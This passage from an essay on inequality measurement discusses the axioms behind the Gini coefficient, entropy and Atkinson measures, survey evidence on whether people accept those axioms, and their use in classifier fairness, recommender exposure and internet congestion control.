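The ranking of the two allocations reverses at α = 0.63, where a gap near 1 counts about 24 times as much as the same gap near 10. Someone who gives the lower gap more weight than that will judge (1, 2, 3, 6) more equal than (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4), and someone who gives it less will rank them the other way.

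Further axioms narrow the range. Transfer sensitivity excludes α of 2 or more. Requiring the within-group part to be a true average leaves only α = 0 and α = 1, and path independence with ordinary group means leaves only α = 0, the mean log deviation. But averaging and path independence concern how the parts add up, and it would be a coincidence if they also gave the right weight to the poor. The mean log deviation counts a gap between incomes near 1 a hundred times as much as the same gap near 10, and an analyst who picks it because it splits neatly also accepts that weighting.

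In *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, Fine writes that most practitioners are content to work with one measure or another, often the Gini coefficient, and that this pragmatism involves "a certain degree of arbitrary ethical judgement".

### Entropy and fair pay

The chemical engineer Venkat Venkatasubramanian argues for a single measure, entropy, in *Fairness Is an Emergent Self-Organized Property of the Free Market for Labor*. On this view, competition among employers pushes salaries towards the distribution with the highest entropy, which is also the fairest. Venkatasubramanian reaches this conclusion separately from the axioms of Lan and colleagues and from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how gases behave by counting arrangements of molecules.

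The axioms alone give only the f_β family, in which entropy is the limit as β tends to 0. Venkatasubramanian also mistakenly lists the Gini coefficient among the measures that Lan and colleagues derive. They name α-fairness, Jain's index and entropy in their abstract, and the Gini coefficient can't belong to the family because it isn't subgroup consistent.

Venkatasubramanian selects entropy from the family by adding the premise that a free market has no central authority to compute and enforce a fairness measure. This premise does not single out entropy, because a market could maximise Jain's index without anyone calculating it, just as it could entropy. The case for entropy therefore depends on the argument from physics.

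That argument counts the ways of assigning N employees to k salary categories. With n₁ people in the first category, n₂ in the second and so on, the number is

W = N! / (n₁! · n₂! · … · n_k!)

If a company pays all of its 1,000 employees $60,000, W is 1. If it pays 800 of them $30,000 and the other 200 $180,000, the total cost is the same but W is more than 10²⁰⁰. When the number of employees N is large, ln W is roughly −N Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of employees in category i.

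This is a different entropy from the one in the f_β family, which uses each person's share of the total pay.

| Salaries | Entropy of shares | Entropy of categories |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 1.386 | 0 |
| (2.9, 2.95, 3.05, 3.1) | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4) | 1.224 | 1.040 |
| (1, 2, 3, 6) | 1.199 | 1.386 |

Equal pay has the highest possible entropy of shares and the lowest possible entropy of categories. For two people, the entropy of categories is 0.693 for (1, 0) and zero for (½, ½), so it violates the starvation axiom when used as a fairness measure. It also does not depend on the size of the differences in pay, since it is the same for (2.9, 2.95, 3.05, 3.1) as for (1, 2, 3, 6). The two arguments therefore support different measures, although the paper uses the letter H for both.

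Venkatasubramanian could reply that, in the paper, pay should match contribution and the axiom favouring equality applies only to employees who contribute equally. That is a reasonable view of fair pay, but the entropy of categories doesn't measure whether pay matches contribution. If the chief executive and a mailroom assistant swapped salaries, each category would contain as many people as before, so the entropy would stay the same. A measure of fair reward has to compare each person's salary with their contribution.

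The paper concludes that the fairest salaries follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the salaries form a bell curve. Maximising entropy gives an exponential distribution instead, as it does for the energies of gas molecules, if the salary categories are evenly spaced and only the number of employees and the total budget are fixed. The lognormal shape comes from additional constraints, which Venkatasubramanian set out in an earlier article. This shape does not determine how unequal the salaries are. The Gini coefficient is 0.28 if the logarithms have a standard deviation of ½, and 0.52 if the standard deviation is 1.

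### The Gini coefficient from Lorenz curves

The best-known argument of this kind for the Gini coefficient is in Aaberge's 1993 working paper, *Theoretical Foundations of Lorenz Curve Orderings*, published in 2001 as *Axiomatic characterization of the Gini coefficient and Lorenz curve orderings*. Aaberge considers a decision-maker whose ranking of Lorenz curves covers every pair without contradictions, is continuous, and never places a curve below one that it dominates.

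The first substantial axiom is *independence*. If one curve is at least as good as another, mixing each with a third curve in the same proportions must not reverse the order. In Aaberge's example, the governments of two societies tax everybody's income at the same rate and pay out the revenue in the same pattern. The axiom requires that this not change which society is more equal.

Suppose a 50 per cent tax funds an equal payment to everyone. Then (1, 2, 3, 6) becomes (2, 2.5, 3, 4.5), and (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4) becomes (1.75, 3.25, 3.5, 3.5). The Gini coefficient halves in both societies, from 0.333 to 0.167 in the first and from 0.229 to 0.115 in the second, so the first remains more unequal. The mean log deviation falls from 0.203 to 0.046 in the first and from 0.266 to 0.038 in the second, so the second is more unequal before the tax and payment but less unequal after. A supporter of the mean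 log deviation can defend this reversal because the policy more than triples the income of the poorest person in the second society. Independence rules out this kind of special concern for people with almost no income.

According to Aaberge, independence leads to formulas that weight income by rank,

V(L) = ∫₀¹ p(u) dL(u)

where u is the fraction of people who are poorer and the weight p(u) never rises with u. The axiom doesn't determine the weights. In the generalised Gini family, p(u) = (k + 1)(1 − u)^k, and k = 1 gives the ordinary Gini coefficient. A larger k gives more weight to the poorest. At k = 3, (1, 2, 3, 6) is more unequal than (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4), at 0.536 against 0.507. At k = 4 it is less unequal, at 0.576 against 0.591. So independence leaves the same kind of choice as the generalised entropy class does.

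Aaberge removes this choice with *dual independence*, which applies the same requirement to the inverse of the Lorenz curve. The inverse curve gives the share of people, counting from the poorest, needed to reach a given share of income. The poorest 50 per cent hold a quarter of the income in (1, 2, 3, 6), and the poorest 43 per cent hold a quarter in (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4), so an equal mixture of the two inverse curves gives 46 per cent. Aaberge explains that, in a society with one poor class and one rich class, someone who accepts only independence will care more about how many people are poor than about how poor they are, while someone who accepts only dual independence will put more emphasis on the poor's share of income.

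A simple example shows how the two axioms together fix the weights. Suppose a fraction a of the people have nothing and the rest share equally. If both formulas score perfect equality as 1 and complete concentration as 0, the rank-weighted formula gives this society (1 − P(a))/(1 − a), where P(a) is the total weight on ranks up to a. The formula from dual independence gives 1 − a. Setting the two equal gives P(a) = 1 − (1 − a)², which is the total for the Gini weights. The working paper assumes that the two scores are equal, but formulas that rank curves in the same order can give them different values.

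Wei found a fault earlier in the argument, in the claim that independence leads to finite, continuous weights. The counterexample is a ranking based on a weighted sum of the Lorenz curve's heights, with weights that grow without limit towards the poorest end. The sum stays finite because the curve falls to zero there. This ranking satisfies every axiom in Aaberge's theorem on independence, but no finite weights can reproduce it.

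To see why, suppose that a tiny fraction of people have nothing and everyone else shares equally. Some mixture of perfect equality and a fixed unequal curve, L(u) = u², is exactly as good as this society. With finite weights, the unequal curve's share of that mixture can't exceed a fixed multiple of the fraction with nothing. For the Gini coefficient, the share is 3 per cent when one person in 100 has nothing and 0.03 per cent when one in 10,000 does. For Wei's ranking, it is 27 per cent and 3 per cent. The share under Wei's ranking shrinks only with the square root of the fraction, so when the fraction is small enough, the share exceeds any multiple that finite weights could allow. A similar counterexample, with weights that grow without limit at the top, disproves the theorem on dual independence.

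Wei therefore adds a condition that, close to perfect equality, the loss from a small departure is at most proportional to its size. With this condition, Wei proves versions of both theorems and then derives the Gini coefficient from the two independence axioms together. The counterexamples undermine the proof of Aaberge's main theorem but don't refute the theorem itself, because each concerns only one independence axiom and the theorem assumes both. Wei leaves open whether the theorem holds without the extra condition.

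Wei introduces the condition for mathematical reasons, but it also excludes the moral view that leaving even one person in 10,000 with nothing is a serious departure from equality. Wei's first counterexample is a coherent way to rank distributions according to that view.

### Inequality aversion

Atkinson (1970) proposed a family of inequality measures rather than looking for a single correct one. He treats a distribution of incomes like a gamble in which each income is equally likely, and judges it by the sum of U(xᵢ), where U rises more slowly as income grows. The *equally distributed equivalent* is the income that would give the same welfare if everyone had it, and his index is the proportion by which it falls short of the mean. Scale invariance then requires U(x) = x^(1−ε)/(1 − ε), or ln x when ε = 1, which leaves only the inequality aversion ε to choose. Kolm had published similar ideas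 in 1969, but Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his article (Aaberge et al., 2017).

We can choose ε by asking how much money we would accept losing in a transfer from one person to another who has half as much. A small transfer raises welfare if the fraction that arrives is more than 2^(−ε), which is 71 per cent at ε = ½, 50 per cent at ε = 1 and 25 per cent at ε = 2. The two allocations in the table of α change order at ε = 0.37, where the fraction is 77 per cent. Someone who would still approve of the transfer with a third of the money lost must therefore call (1, 2, 3, 6) more equal than (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4).

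*Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) says the great value of Atkinson's analysis is that it makes these value judgements explicit. Atkinson found that the ranking of countries by inequality changes with the choice of ε.

The welfare approach still depends on axioms. Adding up U for each person assumes that nobody's contribution to welfare depends on what others have. This is the separability assumption behind subgroup consistency. If welfare weights people by rank instead, the same steps produce the Gini coefficient. With the Gini coefficient's rank weights, the equally distributed equivalent of (1, 2, 3, 6) is 2, a third below the mean of 3. Someone who rejects separability can therefore use Atkinson's method without accepting his index.

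### Choosing axioms to fit a formula

Economists had used the Gini coefficient for decades before anyone characterised it, so they knew in advance which formula the axioms had to produce. One might suspect, then, that a theorist can find axioms for any favourite measure. *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement* provides some evidence for this, since it axiomatically characterises even simple rankings such as those based on top income shares, which ignore every transfer among people outside the top group.

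The Gini coefficient has several characterisations. Dominique Thon's, published in 1982, relies on an axiom called equidistance. *On Thon's axiomatization* (1986) gives a simpler proof by slightly strengthening another axiom. *An elementary characterization of the Gini index* (2015) derives the coefficient from scale invariance, anonymity, a standard scale and a separability condition for distributions that rank people in the same order.

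The usual reply is that these theorems show what users of a measure are committed to. Aaberge writes that applying the Gini coefficient means supporting both independence axioms. This is true even of users who have never heard of them, because the formula satisfies both axioms. Having several characterisations makes a measure easier to criticise, since a reader who rejects one axiom on any of the lists has a reason to reject the measure.

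The theorems don't settle which axioms to accept. Shorrocks's axioms exclude the Gini coefficient, and Aaberge's axioms together with Wei's condition exclude every generalised entropy measure. Both sets include the standard axioms, so the choice between them depends on whether subgroup consistency or the two independence axioms are more convincing.

One test of an axiom is whether somebody who had never seen the formula would want it. The transfer principle passes easily, and subgroup consistency has at least the support of governments that want regional progress to show up in national figures. Independence has some appeal in the tax example. Dual independence does much worse, because few people have any view about averaging the numbers of people who hold a given share of income. Without dual independence, Aaberge's argument does not determine k.

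## Whether people accept the axioms

Most people don't know the formulas, so researchers can ask them to compare distributions and check whether their answers follow the axioms. *Measurement of Income Inequality* (Amiel and Cowell, 1992) reports the answers of 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany who had some training in economics but had not taken a course on measuring inequality. Amiel and Cowell's book *Thinking about Inequality* (1999) also covers social welfare, income growth and poverty.

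The questionnaire began with pairs of short lists of incomes, such as this one:

A = (1, 4, 7, 10, 13)

B = (1, 5, 6, 10, 13)

The students had to choose the more unequal list or say that the two were equally unequal. If the person with 7 in A gives one unit to the person with 4, the result is B, so B is less unequal under the transfer principle. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.343 to 0.331. Only 35 per cent of the students said A was more unequal, about as many as guessing would produce. B was chosen by 42 per cent, and 22 per cent saw no difference.

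A second set of questions presented the same principles in words. In the question on transfers, a richer person gave money to a poorer one and remained richer, while nobody else's income changed. This time 60 per cent agreed that inequality had fallen, and 24 per cent chose the answer that nobody can say how inequality has changed, because other people's relative positions have changed too.

In *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, Jancewicz repeated the questionnaire with 132 students in Warsaw. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each axiom.

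| Axiom | Original, numbers | Original, words | Warsaw, numbers | Warsaw, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer principle | 35 | 60 | 38 | 55 |
| Scale invariance | 37 | 47 | 16 | 45 |
| Translation invariance | 17 | 35 | 26 | 60 |
| Replication invariance | 58 | 66 | 51 | 60 |
| Decomposability | 57 | 40 | 51 | 27 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Someone guessing among three options would agree with the transfer principle a third of the time but with scale invariance only a ninth of the time. This is because agreeing with scale invariance in the numerical test took two answers, that doubling (5, 8, 10) left inequality unchanged and that adding 5 to each income lowered it. The 37 per cent for scale invariance is therefore better evidence of a real opinion than the 35 per cent for the transfer principle.

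The questions on decomposability test something closer to subgroup consistency. Students compared (4, 8, 9) with (5, 6, 10), and again after two people with 7 had joined each list. Anyone who gave the same answer both times counted as a supporter. This test is too easy, since even the Gini coefficient passes it, with values of 0.159 for both short lists and 0.126 for both long ones. In the verbal version, 45 per cent of the original students said they would need to know the exact distributions, which is the correct answer for anyone who thinks in terms of the Gini coefficient.

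### Why numbers and words give different answers

In Warsaw, students' numerical answers about transfers were almost unrelated to their verbal answers. Both answers agreed with the principle for 23 per cent of students, compared with about 21 per cent expected if the two answers were unrelated.

Jancewicz interviewed ten of the students, most of whom had given several conflicting answers. Most had not noticed that a transfer turns A into B. Those who rejected the principle often pointed out that the gaps in A are all the same, whereas B breaks the pattern and leaves the poorest person further behind the others. When they read the verbal question, they pictured a rich person giving to a poor one, not a person with 7 giving to a person with 4. After Jancewicz pointed out the conflict, all but one reluctantly changed one of their answers. The remaining student kept the principle but made an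 exception for this list.

Some students also used "the same" to mean "I don't know". In the Warsaw sample, 24 per cent said that neither doubling incomes nor adding 5 to each income changed inequality, although no useful measure can satisfy both invariance axioms. When Jancewicz showed students who gave both answers all three lists together, most ranked them at different levels of inequality.

The verbal questions also have faults. They gave a supporting reason for only some of the possible answers, and they let people endorse a general rule while thinking only of its easiest cases. The numerical questions make people consider a hard case, but a person can answer one without seeing which principle it tests.

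### Which transfers people accept

Later studies used more lists. Five of these studies, with 134 to 653 students each, asked about transfers within (2, 5, 9, 20, 30). In one of the five, *Why Do People Violate the Transfer Principle?*, Amiel, Cowell and Slottje (2004) questioned economics students at 17 American universities. In each of the five, at most 26 per cent of students always gave the answer that the principle requires.

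*Does the Gini index represent* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2024) reports an online experiment from January 2021 that was not limited to students. Its 1,028 participants were chosen to match the French population by sex, age, employment and income. Each compared 40 pairs of lists that differed by a transfer of one unit between two of five people. Participants accepted that the transfer reduced inequality in 38 per cent of cases, denied it in 20 per cent and saw no difference in 42 per cent.

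Four further questions tested participants' understanding of the task by asking them to compare an unequal list with one in which everybody had 10. Only 448 people got all four right. In this group, acceptance rose to 52 per cent and rejection fell to 14 per cent. The weak form of the transfer principle also allows the answer "no difference", so 86 per cent of this group's answers were compatible with it.

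Acceptance depended on who took part in the transfer. The student figures below are the lowest and highest from the five studies.

| Transfer of one unit | Students | French participants who passed the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Richest person gives to poorest | 54–80% | 67% |
| Someone else gives to poorest | not tested | 59% |
| Richest person gives to someone else | 47–71% | 52% |
| Neither richest nor poorest takes part | 33–58% | 39% |

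Aymeric and Magdalou link this pattern to the cautious rankings of Chateauneuf and Moyes. Some people may call a transfer equalising only if everyone poorer than the recipient gains at least as much, or everyone richer than the giver loses at least as much.

A simpler explanation is that people follow something like the Gini coefficient but make mistakes. A transfer from the richest of five people to the poorest lowers the coefficient four times as much as one between neighbours in the ranking, so its effect is easier to notice. Such mistakes would produce most of the pattern in the table, but they would not explain why people prefer transfers that help the poorest to transfers that tax the richest, since both change the coefficient equally on average in this experiment.

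Random mistakes also would not explain why more of the original students rejected the principle than accepted it for (1, 4, 7, 10, 13). The even spacing of that list may matter, as the Warsaw interviews suggest. The French results are consistent with this. Participants who passed the checks accepted 32 per cent of transfers involving neither the richest nor the poorest when the starting list was evenly spaced, and 41 to 43 per cent for the other four lists. But the evenly spaced list always came first, so practice could also explain the difference.

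Aymeric and Magdalou estimated how each person weighted incomes. Rank-based weights fitted better than Atkinson's utility function for about 70 per cent of those who passed the checks. In the generalised Gini family, where k = 1 is the ordinary Gini coefficient, the median k was 1.04 or 1.23, depending on the estimation method. The median person's views are therefore close to the Gini coefficient, but opinions vary widely. About a quarter of people had a k above 4, high enough to rank (1, 2, 3, 6) as more equal than (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4), while the median person would rank them the other way.

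Some common judgements fit none of the standard measures. Amiel and Cowell also asked students to compare (5, 5, 5, 10), (5, 5, 10, 10) and (5, 10, 10, 10). The most common answer, given by 42 per cent, was that inequality falls and then rises. The Gini coefficient does the opposite, going from 0.150 to 0.167 to 0.107, and no generalised entropy measure can fall and then rise over these lists. These students may have objected to one person being set apart from the rest, whether rich or poor. Some of the Warsaw students gave a similar reason for rejecting replication invariance, saying that in a doubled population everyone has someone else in the same position. Jancewicz warns, however, that answers about the three lists depend heavily on the wording and order of the questions.

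### Relative and absolute judgements

Neither scale invariance nor translation invariance has majority support when people have to apply it consistently. Barletta, Ferreira and Salvucci (2023), in *Absolute or relative*, cite a Spanish survey in which 30 per cent supported scale invariance and 19 per cent supported translation invariance. In a survey of more than 1,700 German students, which they also cite, the figures were 39 and 31 per cent.

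Barletta and colleagues put similar questions to 1,193 people aged 15 to 33 in the Mozambican cities of Maputo and Beira. One village had two households with incomes of 1,000 and 10,000 meticais. Participants compared it with a village where both incomes were twice as high, and with another where both were 2,000 higher.

| Compared with the first village | More equal | Less equal | The same |
|---|---|---|---|
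| Incomes doubled | 42% | 39% | 19% |
| 2,000 added to each income | 70% | 19% | 11% |

Only 11 per cent answered both questions as scale invariance requires, and 4 per cent as translation invariance requires. A quarter took the intermediate view, that doubling all incomes raises inequality and adding the same amount to each lowers it. The largest group, 34 per cent, thought that both changes made the village more equal. Barletta and colleagues suggest that these people may have treated any rise in income as a fall in inequality. If so, they were judging how well off the village was.

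The intermediate view could also depend on starting incomes. Amiel and Cowell (1997), in *Income transformation and income inequality*, found that the level of incomes in the lists affects whether scale or translation invariance better describes people's answers.

Martin Ravallion asked his students at Georgetown University to take a side, and 270 of 320 replied. He reports in *Student views on inequality* that about half thought of inequality in relative terms and half in absolute terms.

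Lembregts and Pandelaere (2014), in *A 20% income increase for everyone?*, found that equal percentage rises made people perceive more inequality, even when buying power stayed the same. By contrast, *Are Fairness Perceptions Shaped by Income Inequality?* (2022) found that people in Latin America tended to see the distribution as more unfair when relative measures of inequality rose, and as less unfair when absolute measures rose. The Latin American result is weak evidence that people think in relative terms, because economic growth widens absolute gaps and may also make people more content with the distribution.

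The wording of a question can affect people's judgements of fairness as much as the distribution does. The survey experiment in *Communication matters* (2023) described three levels of wealth inequality in four ways, using large amounts of money, small amounts, percentages, or multiples. Judgements differed notably between the descriptions.

### What the answers can show

If the axioms are meant to describe what people mean by inequality, widespread rejection of an axiom is evidence against it. In that case, a government that reports the Gini coefficient as "inequality" may be misleading its readers. *The subjective approach to the measurement of income inequality* (Amiel, 1998) surveys research that takes people's views into account in this way.

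This descriptive view depends on people having a reasonably stable idea of inequality, so answers that change with the format count against it. In Warsaw, people's verbal and numerical answers about transfers were nearly independent. This is a serious problem for the view, because when someone accepts a principle in words but rejects it in numbers, it is unclear which answer shows what they mean. The pattern in the table of transfers is more favourable to the view, because it recurs across countries and over more than twenty years.

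Others treat the axioms as norms for how people ought to compare distributions. People often misapply principles that they accept, so a wrong answer about a list of numbers is weak evidence that they reject the principle. The French checks support this reply. Participants failed to identify five equal incomes as the more equal list in 38 per cent of cases, which Aymeric and Magdalou reasonably treated as a possible sign of confusion or carelessness. But anyone who calls that answer a mistake needs a reason to treat the rejection of a transfer as an opinion and not as another mistake.

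People's rejection of the principle is evidence against it only if the rejection survives reflection, as when someone sees the transfer, understands the principle and still says that inequality has risen because the poorest person is further behind. Such evidence isn't conclusive, since a majority can be wrong about a norm, but defenders then need an argument such as Adler's and can't just say that the principle is obvious.

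Few of the studies come close to this test. Most of Amiel and Cowell's students who gave two conflicting answers about transfers showed no wish to change their numerical answer. This looks like considered rejection of the axiom, but the Warsaw interviews suggest that many such students never noticed the conflict. Jancewicz proposes a computer questionnaire that shows people their earlier answers at the right moment. It could also record which answer they give up, and why.

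Paying participants is another way to encourage careful answers, since it can make their choices matter to them. Hey and Pasca, in *Inferring Social Preferences over Income Distributions through Axioms*, ran what may be the first experiment with incentives in which people choose principles directly, such as Rawls's concern for the worst-off or the Lorenz criterion. But payment may also bring in self-interest, and it can't show whether a norm is correct.

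The claim that people who reject an axiom are mistaken is more convincing for some axioms than for others. People who see more inequality when prices and incomes rise by the same percentage are probably reacting to the larger numbers, but whether doubling everyone's real income raises inequality is a value judgement. Ravallion's students split evenly on that question, which is a good reason to publish an absolute measure alongside the Gini coefficient.

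## Use in automated decisions and shared computing

Economists mostly use inequality measures to describe existing distributions. Engineers also use them to choose between systems, so a quirk in the measure can affect how the chosen system treats people.

### Benefits from a classifier

A *classifier* is a program that sorts cases into categories, for example by approving or rejecting loan applications. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, wanted to say which of two unfair classifiers is more unfair. They turn each decision into a benefit for the person concerned and apply an inequality measure to the list of benefits. If yᵢ is 1 when person i deserves approval and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is 1 when the classifier approves them and 0 otherwise, the benefit is

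bᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ + 1

Speicher and colleagues assign a benefit of 0 to a wrongful rejection, 1 to a correct decision and 2 to a wrongful approval. They chose the generalised entropy class because of the axioms it satisfies, especially additive decomposability, and used GE(2) in their experiments. The mean log deviation would be useless here because one wrongful rejection makes it infinite.

Their example has ten people in three groups.

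| Classifier | Benefits in each group | Between | Within | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | (1, 1), (1, 0, 2, 2), (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| C₂ | (0, 2), (2, 0, 1, 1), (0, 2, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Switching from C₁ to C₂ removes the gap between the groups but raises total unfairness, because C₂ makes six errors and C₁ only four.

Speicher and colleagues prove a general version. If the classifier with the lowest total inequality, among those that meet some accuracy requirement, doesn't also have the smallest between-group part, then minimising that part alone must give a higher total. This is close to a truism, since minimising one term of a sum can't give a lower total than minimising the whole sum. It doesn't show that adding a group-fairness rule to an ordinary classifier raises total inequality, because that classifier may not have had the lowest total to begin with.

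In an experiment on records of 5,786 criminal defendants, classifiers predicted who would reoffend within two years. The researchers gradually tightened a constraint meant to equalise false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As they tightened it, inequality among the white defendants rose almost steadily, and at some settings total unfairness was higher than without the constraint.

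Much of this total is simply error. If e is the error rate, and d is the share of people wrongly approved minus the share wrongly rejected, then

GE(2) = (e − d²) / (2(1 + d)²)

When the two kinds of error are equally common, as in the table, total unfairness is half the error rate. A rise in the total may therefore reflect only a loss of accuracy in the classifier, which supporters of a group-fairness rule usually expect and accept.

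The formula also favours wrongful approvals over wrongful rejections. Suppose a classifier cannot distinguish between 100 loan applicants, 10 of whom deserve a loan. Rejecting everyone makes 10 errors and scores 0.056, while approving everyone makes 90 errors and scores 0.012. Speicher and colleagues use a case like this to show that the fairest classifier can be far less accurate than the most accurate one. This happens because the measure is scale-invariant. Approving everyone instead of rejecting everyone adds 1 to each benefit, which leaves the variance at 0.09 but more than doubles the mean. A translation-invariant measure would rate the two policies as equally fair.

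Scale invariance is harder to defend for these benefits than for incomes. An income of zero means no income, but there is no such reason to score a wrongful rejection as 0. Suppose one classifier wrongly rejects 10 people in 100 and another wrongly approves 12. With benefits of 0, 1 and 2, they score 0.056 and 0.042, so the second counts as fairer. With benefits of 2, 3 and 4, they score 0.00535 and 0.00542, and the order reverses. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the right values depend on the task and may be hard to determine.

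They consider it an advantage that the between-group part takes account of group size. In their example, group A has 70 per cent of the people and group B has 30 per cent. If the false positive rate is 80 per cent in A and 60 per cent in B, the between-group part is 0.06. If the rates are swapped, it is 0.04. The same gap therefore produces a lower value when the smaller group has the higher error rate, which is the opposite of what anyone worried about minorities would want. Here too, the between-group variance is the same in both cases and only the mean differs.

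### Losses and financial risk

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, start from losses instead of benefits. They calculate the classifier's average loss in each group, such as its error rate, and combine the group losses into a single number R for the classifier to minimise. Their seven axioms require that R

- be convex
- double when all the losses double
- never rise when no group's loss rises
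- rise by c when every group's loss rises by c
- exceed the average loss unless all the groups have the same loss
- depend only on how the losses are distributed, not on which group has which
- satisfy a weak form of continuity.

Finance theorists had already studied measures with most of these properties, called *coherent risk measures*, to judge the possible losses on an investment.

Subtracting the average loss from R gives a measure of inequality between groups. It is an absolute measure, since adding c to every loss raises both R and the average by c and leaves their difference unchanged. For groups of equal size, it is one of the convex fairness measures of Tsang and Shehadeh.

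The main example is *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in the worst-off fraction of the population. If four equal groups have error rates of 10, 20, 30 and 60 per cent, the measure is 30 per cent for the whole population, 45 per cent for the worst-off half and 60 per cent for the worst-off quarter. Shrinking the fraction therefore moves the measure from Harsanyi's average to Rawls's concern for the worst-off group.

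The requirement that R never rise when no group's loss rises excludes some natural choices, such as the average loss plus the standard deviation. Suppose two groups, one with 90 per cent of the people and the other with 10 per cent, both have an error rate of 0.20, and a new classifier eliminates all errors in the smaller group. The average falls to 0.18, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.06, so R rises from 0.20 to 0.24 although the change helps one group and harms nobody. Williamson and Menon exclude this formula on the grounds that it is not convex, which seems to be a mistake, because the standard deviation is convex.

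Averaging the losses in each group hides any inequality within it. *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) and *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) address this while keeping the coherent risk measures. They can use one risk measure to summarise the losses inside each group and another to combine the groups. One option in the 2026 paper is to add the average excess above the mean instead of the standard deviation. In the two-group example, this gives 0.18 + 0.018 = 0.198, so the improvement lowers R as it should.

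### Profiles and constraints instead of a single score

Researchers still use the measure that Speicher and colleagues proposed. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) includes it because it separates individual bias from group bias, but the printed formula has the wrong sign, so every unequal list would score below zero. *GF-Score* (2026) applies inequality measures to a classifier's certified robustness, a guarantee about how much an input can change before the output does. The recipients in its allocation are categories of input rather than people.

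The main recent criticism is of measuring inequality with a single number. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, study how recommender systems distribute attention among providers such as musicians. An item in position r of a user's list earns 1/log₂(r + 1) units of exposure, so first place earns 1 and third place earns ½. They calculate GE(α) for a range of α and split each total into inequality within and between groups of providers. On three real datasets, the ranking of recommendation methods reversed several times as α changed. Some methods with similar totals also differed in whether the inequality lay mostly within groups or between them. Reporting GE(α) for several values of α shows how the choice of α affects the ranking, but when the rankings conflict, someone still has to decide which providers matter most.

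Other researchers have replaced inequality measures altogether. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, use social welfare functions, which can serve as a constraint while the classifier minimises its errors. En, Faenza and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Online Resource Allocation*, constrain pairs of people. Their example is refugee resettlement, where a program that maximises total employment may send one refugee to a city and a nearly identical one to a remote area with few jobs. They require that

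γ · (difference in expected outcomes) ≤ distance between the two people

for everyone who arrives in the same batch. With γ = 1, two people who are 0.1 apart can have chances of employment that differ by at most 0.1. A lottery can meet this condition even though only one of them gets the place in the city.

This rule gives up anonymity because it depends on who receives each outcome. It therefore addresses a problem that no anonymous measure can detect, since swapping the outcomes of two very different people leaves every such measure unchanged. But someone has to define the distance between people, and an official who thinks two refugees differ greatly can justify treating them very differently.

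### Jain's index and congestion control

Anonymity causes a different problem on the internet, where congestion-control algorithms set how fast each sender transmits. Developers often test a new algorithm against an established one on the same link and report Jain's index. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, object that the index is 0.61 whether the new algorithm gets 90 megabits per second and the old one 10, or the reverse. People who never chose the new algorithm have grounds for complaint only in the first case.

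They also object that equal sharing is too ambitious a standard, since even connections using the same widely used algorithm don't get equal shares, and there is no agreed limit on how far a new algorithm may fall short. They add that the index is usually applied to throughput, but a video call also needs low delay, which should be minimised rather than divided equally.

Ware and colleagues propose measuring *harm*, the proportion by which a newcomer worsens an existing connection's performance. If a video call runs at 15 megabits per second alone and at 10 when a roommate starts a download, the harm to throughput is 5/15 = 0.33. A new algorithm is acceptable if it harms connections using the old algorithm no more than they harm each other. The rule is practical, but it accepts existing unfairness as the standard, as Ware and colleagues acknowledge. They still consider fairness measures useful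 when all connections use the same algorithm.

In *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) refine the measure. They ran three connections using BBR, Google's algorithm, against one using Cubic, the usual algorithm in Linux. Jain's index was 0.8 under two sets of network conditions, although Cubic dominated in one and BBR in the other. *Relative harm* is the measured harm minus the harm that equal sharing would cause. On a link of 100 megabits per second, a Cubic connection that shares equally with three others loses 75 per cent of its speed. If it gets only 5 megabits per second, it loses 95 per cent, so relative harm is 0.2. If it gets 45, it loses 55 per cent, so relative harm is −0.2. Jain's index is 0.82 in both cases if the BBR connections split the rest equally.

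Equal sharing has thus returned as the baseline, at least for long transfers. For short ones, Ware and colleagues subtract the harm that the old algorithm causes itself. The idea has influenced standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose working group on congestion control now says it is important to understand whether a proposed algorithm could do more harm than those already standardised.

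### When a connection starves

In *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (2022), Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan proved that a broad class of algorithms can't always avoid starvation. They define starvation differently from the axiom, which compares (1, 0) with an equal split. A connection starves by their definition if no fixed limit, however large, eventually bounds the ratio of the faster connection's throughput to the slower one's, so a ratio that settled at a million to one would not count as starvation.

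The theorem covers algorithms that keep delay within a narrow range. Many of them infer their fair rate from how long packets wait in a queue. If an algorithm tries to keep four 1,500-byte packets in the queue, they take 0.5 milliseconds to clear at 96 megabits per second and 0.05 milliseconds at 960. An error of 0.45 milliseconds can therefore change the sending rate tenfold, and Wi-Fi alone can add tens of milliseconds of unrelated delay. If this unrelated delay can vary by more than twice the range in which the algorithm settles, some pattern of delays can produce any given ratio between two flows' sending rates. An algorithm can have at most two of three properties: high throughput, a small and bounded range of delay, and no starvation.

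In experiments with BBR and two other algorithms, one connection got about ten times as much bandwidth as the other. Jain's index for two connections is 0.60 at ten to one and 0.50 at a million to one, so it barely distinguishes a large gap from starvation. The Atkinson index with ε = 1 rises from 0.43 to 0.998 between the same two ratios.

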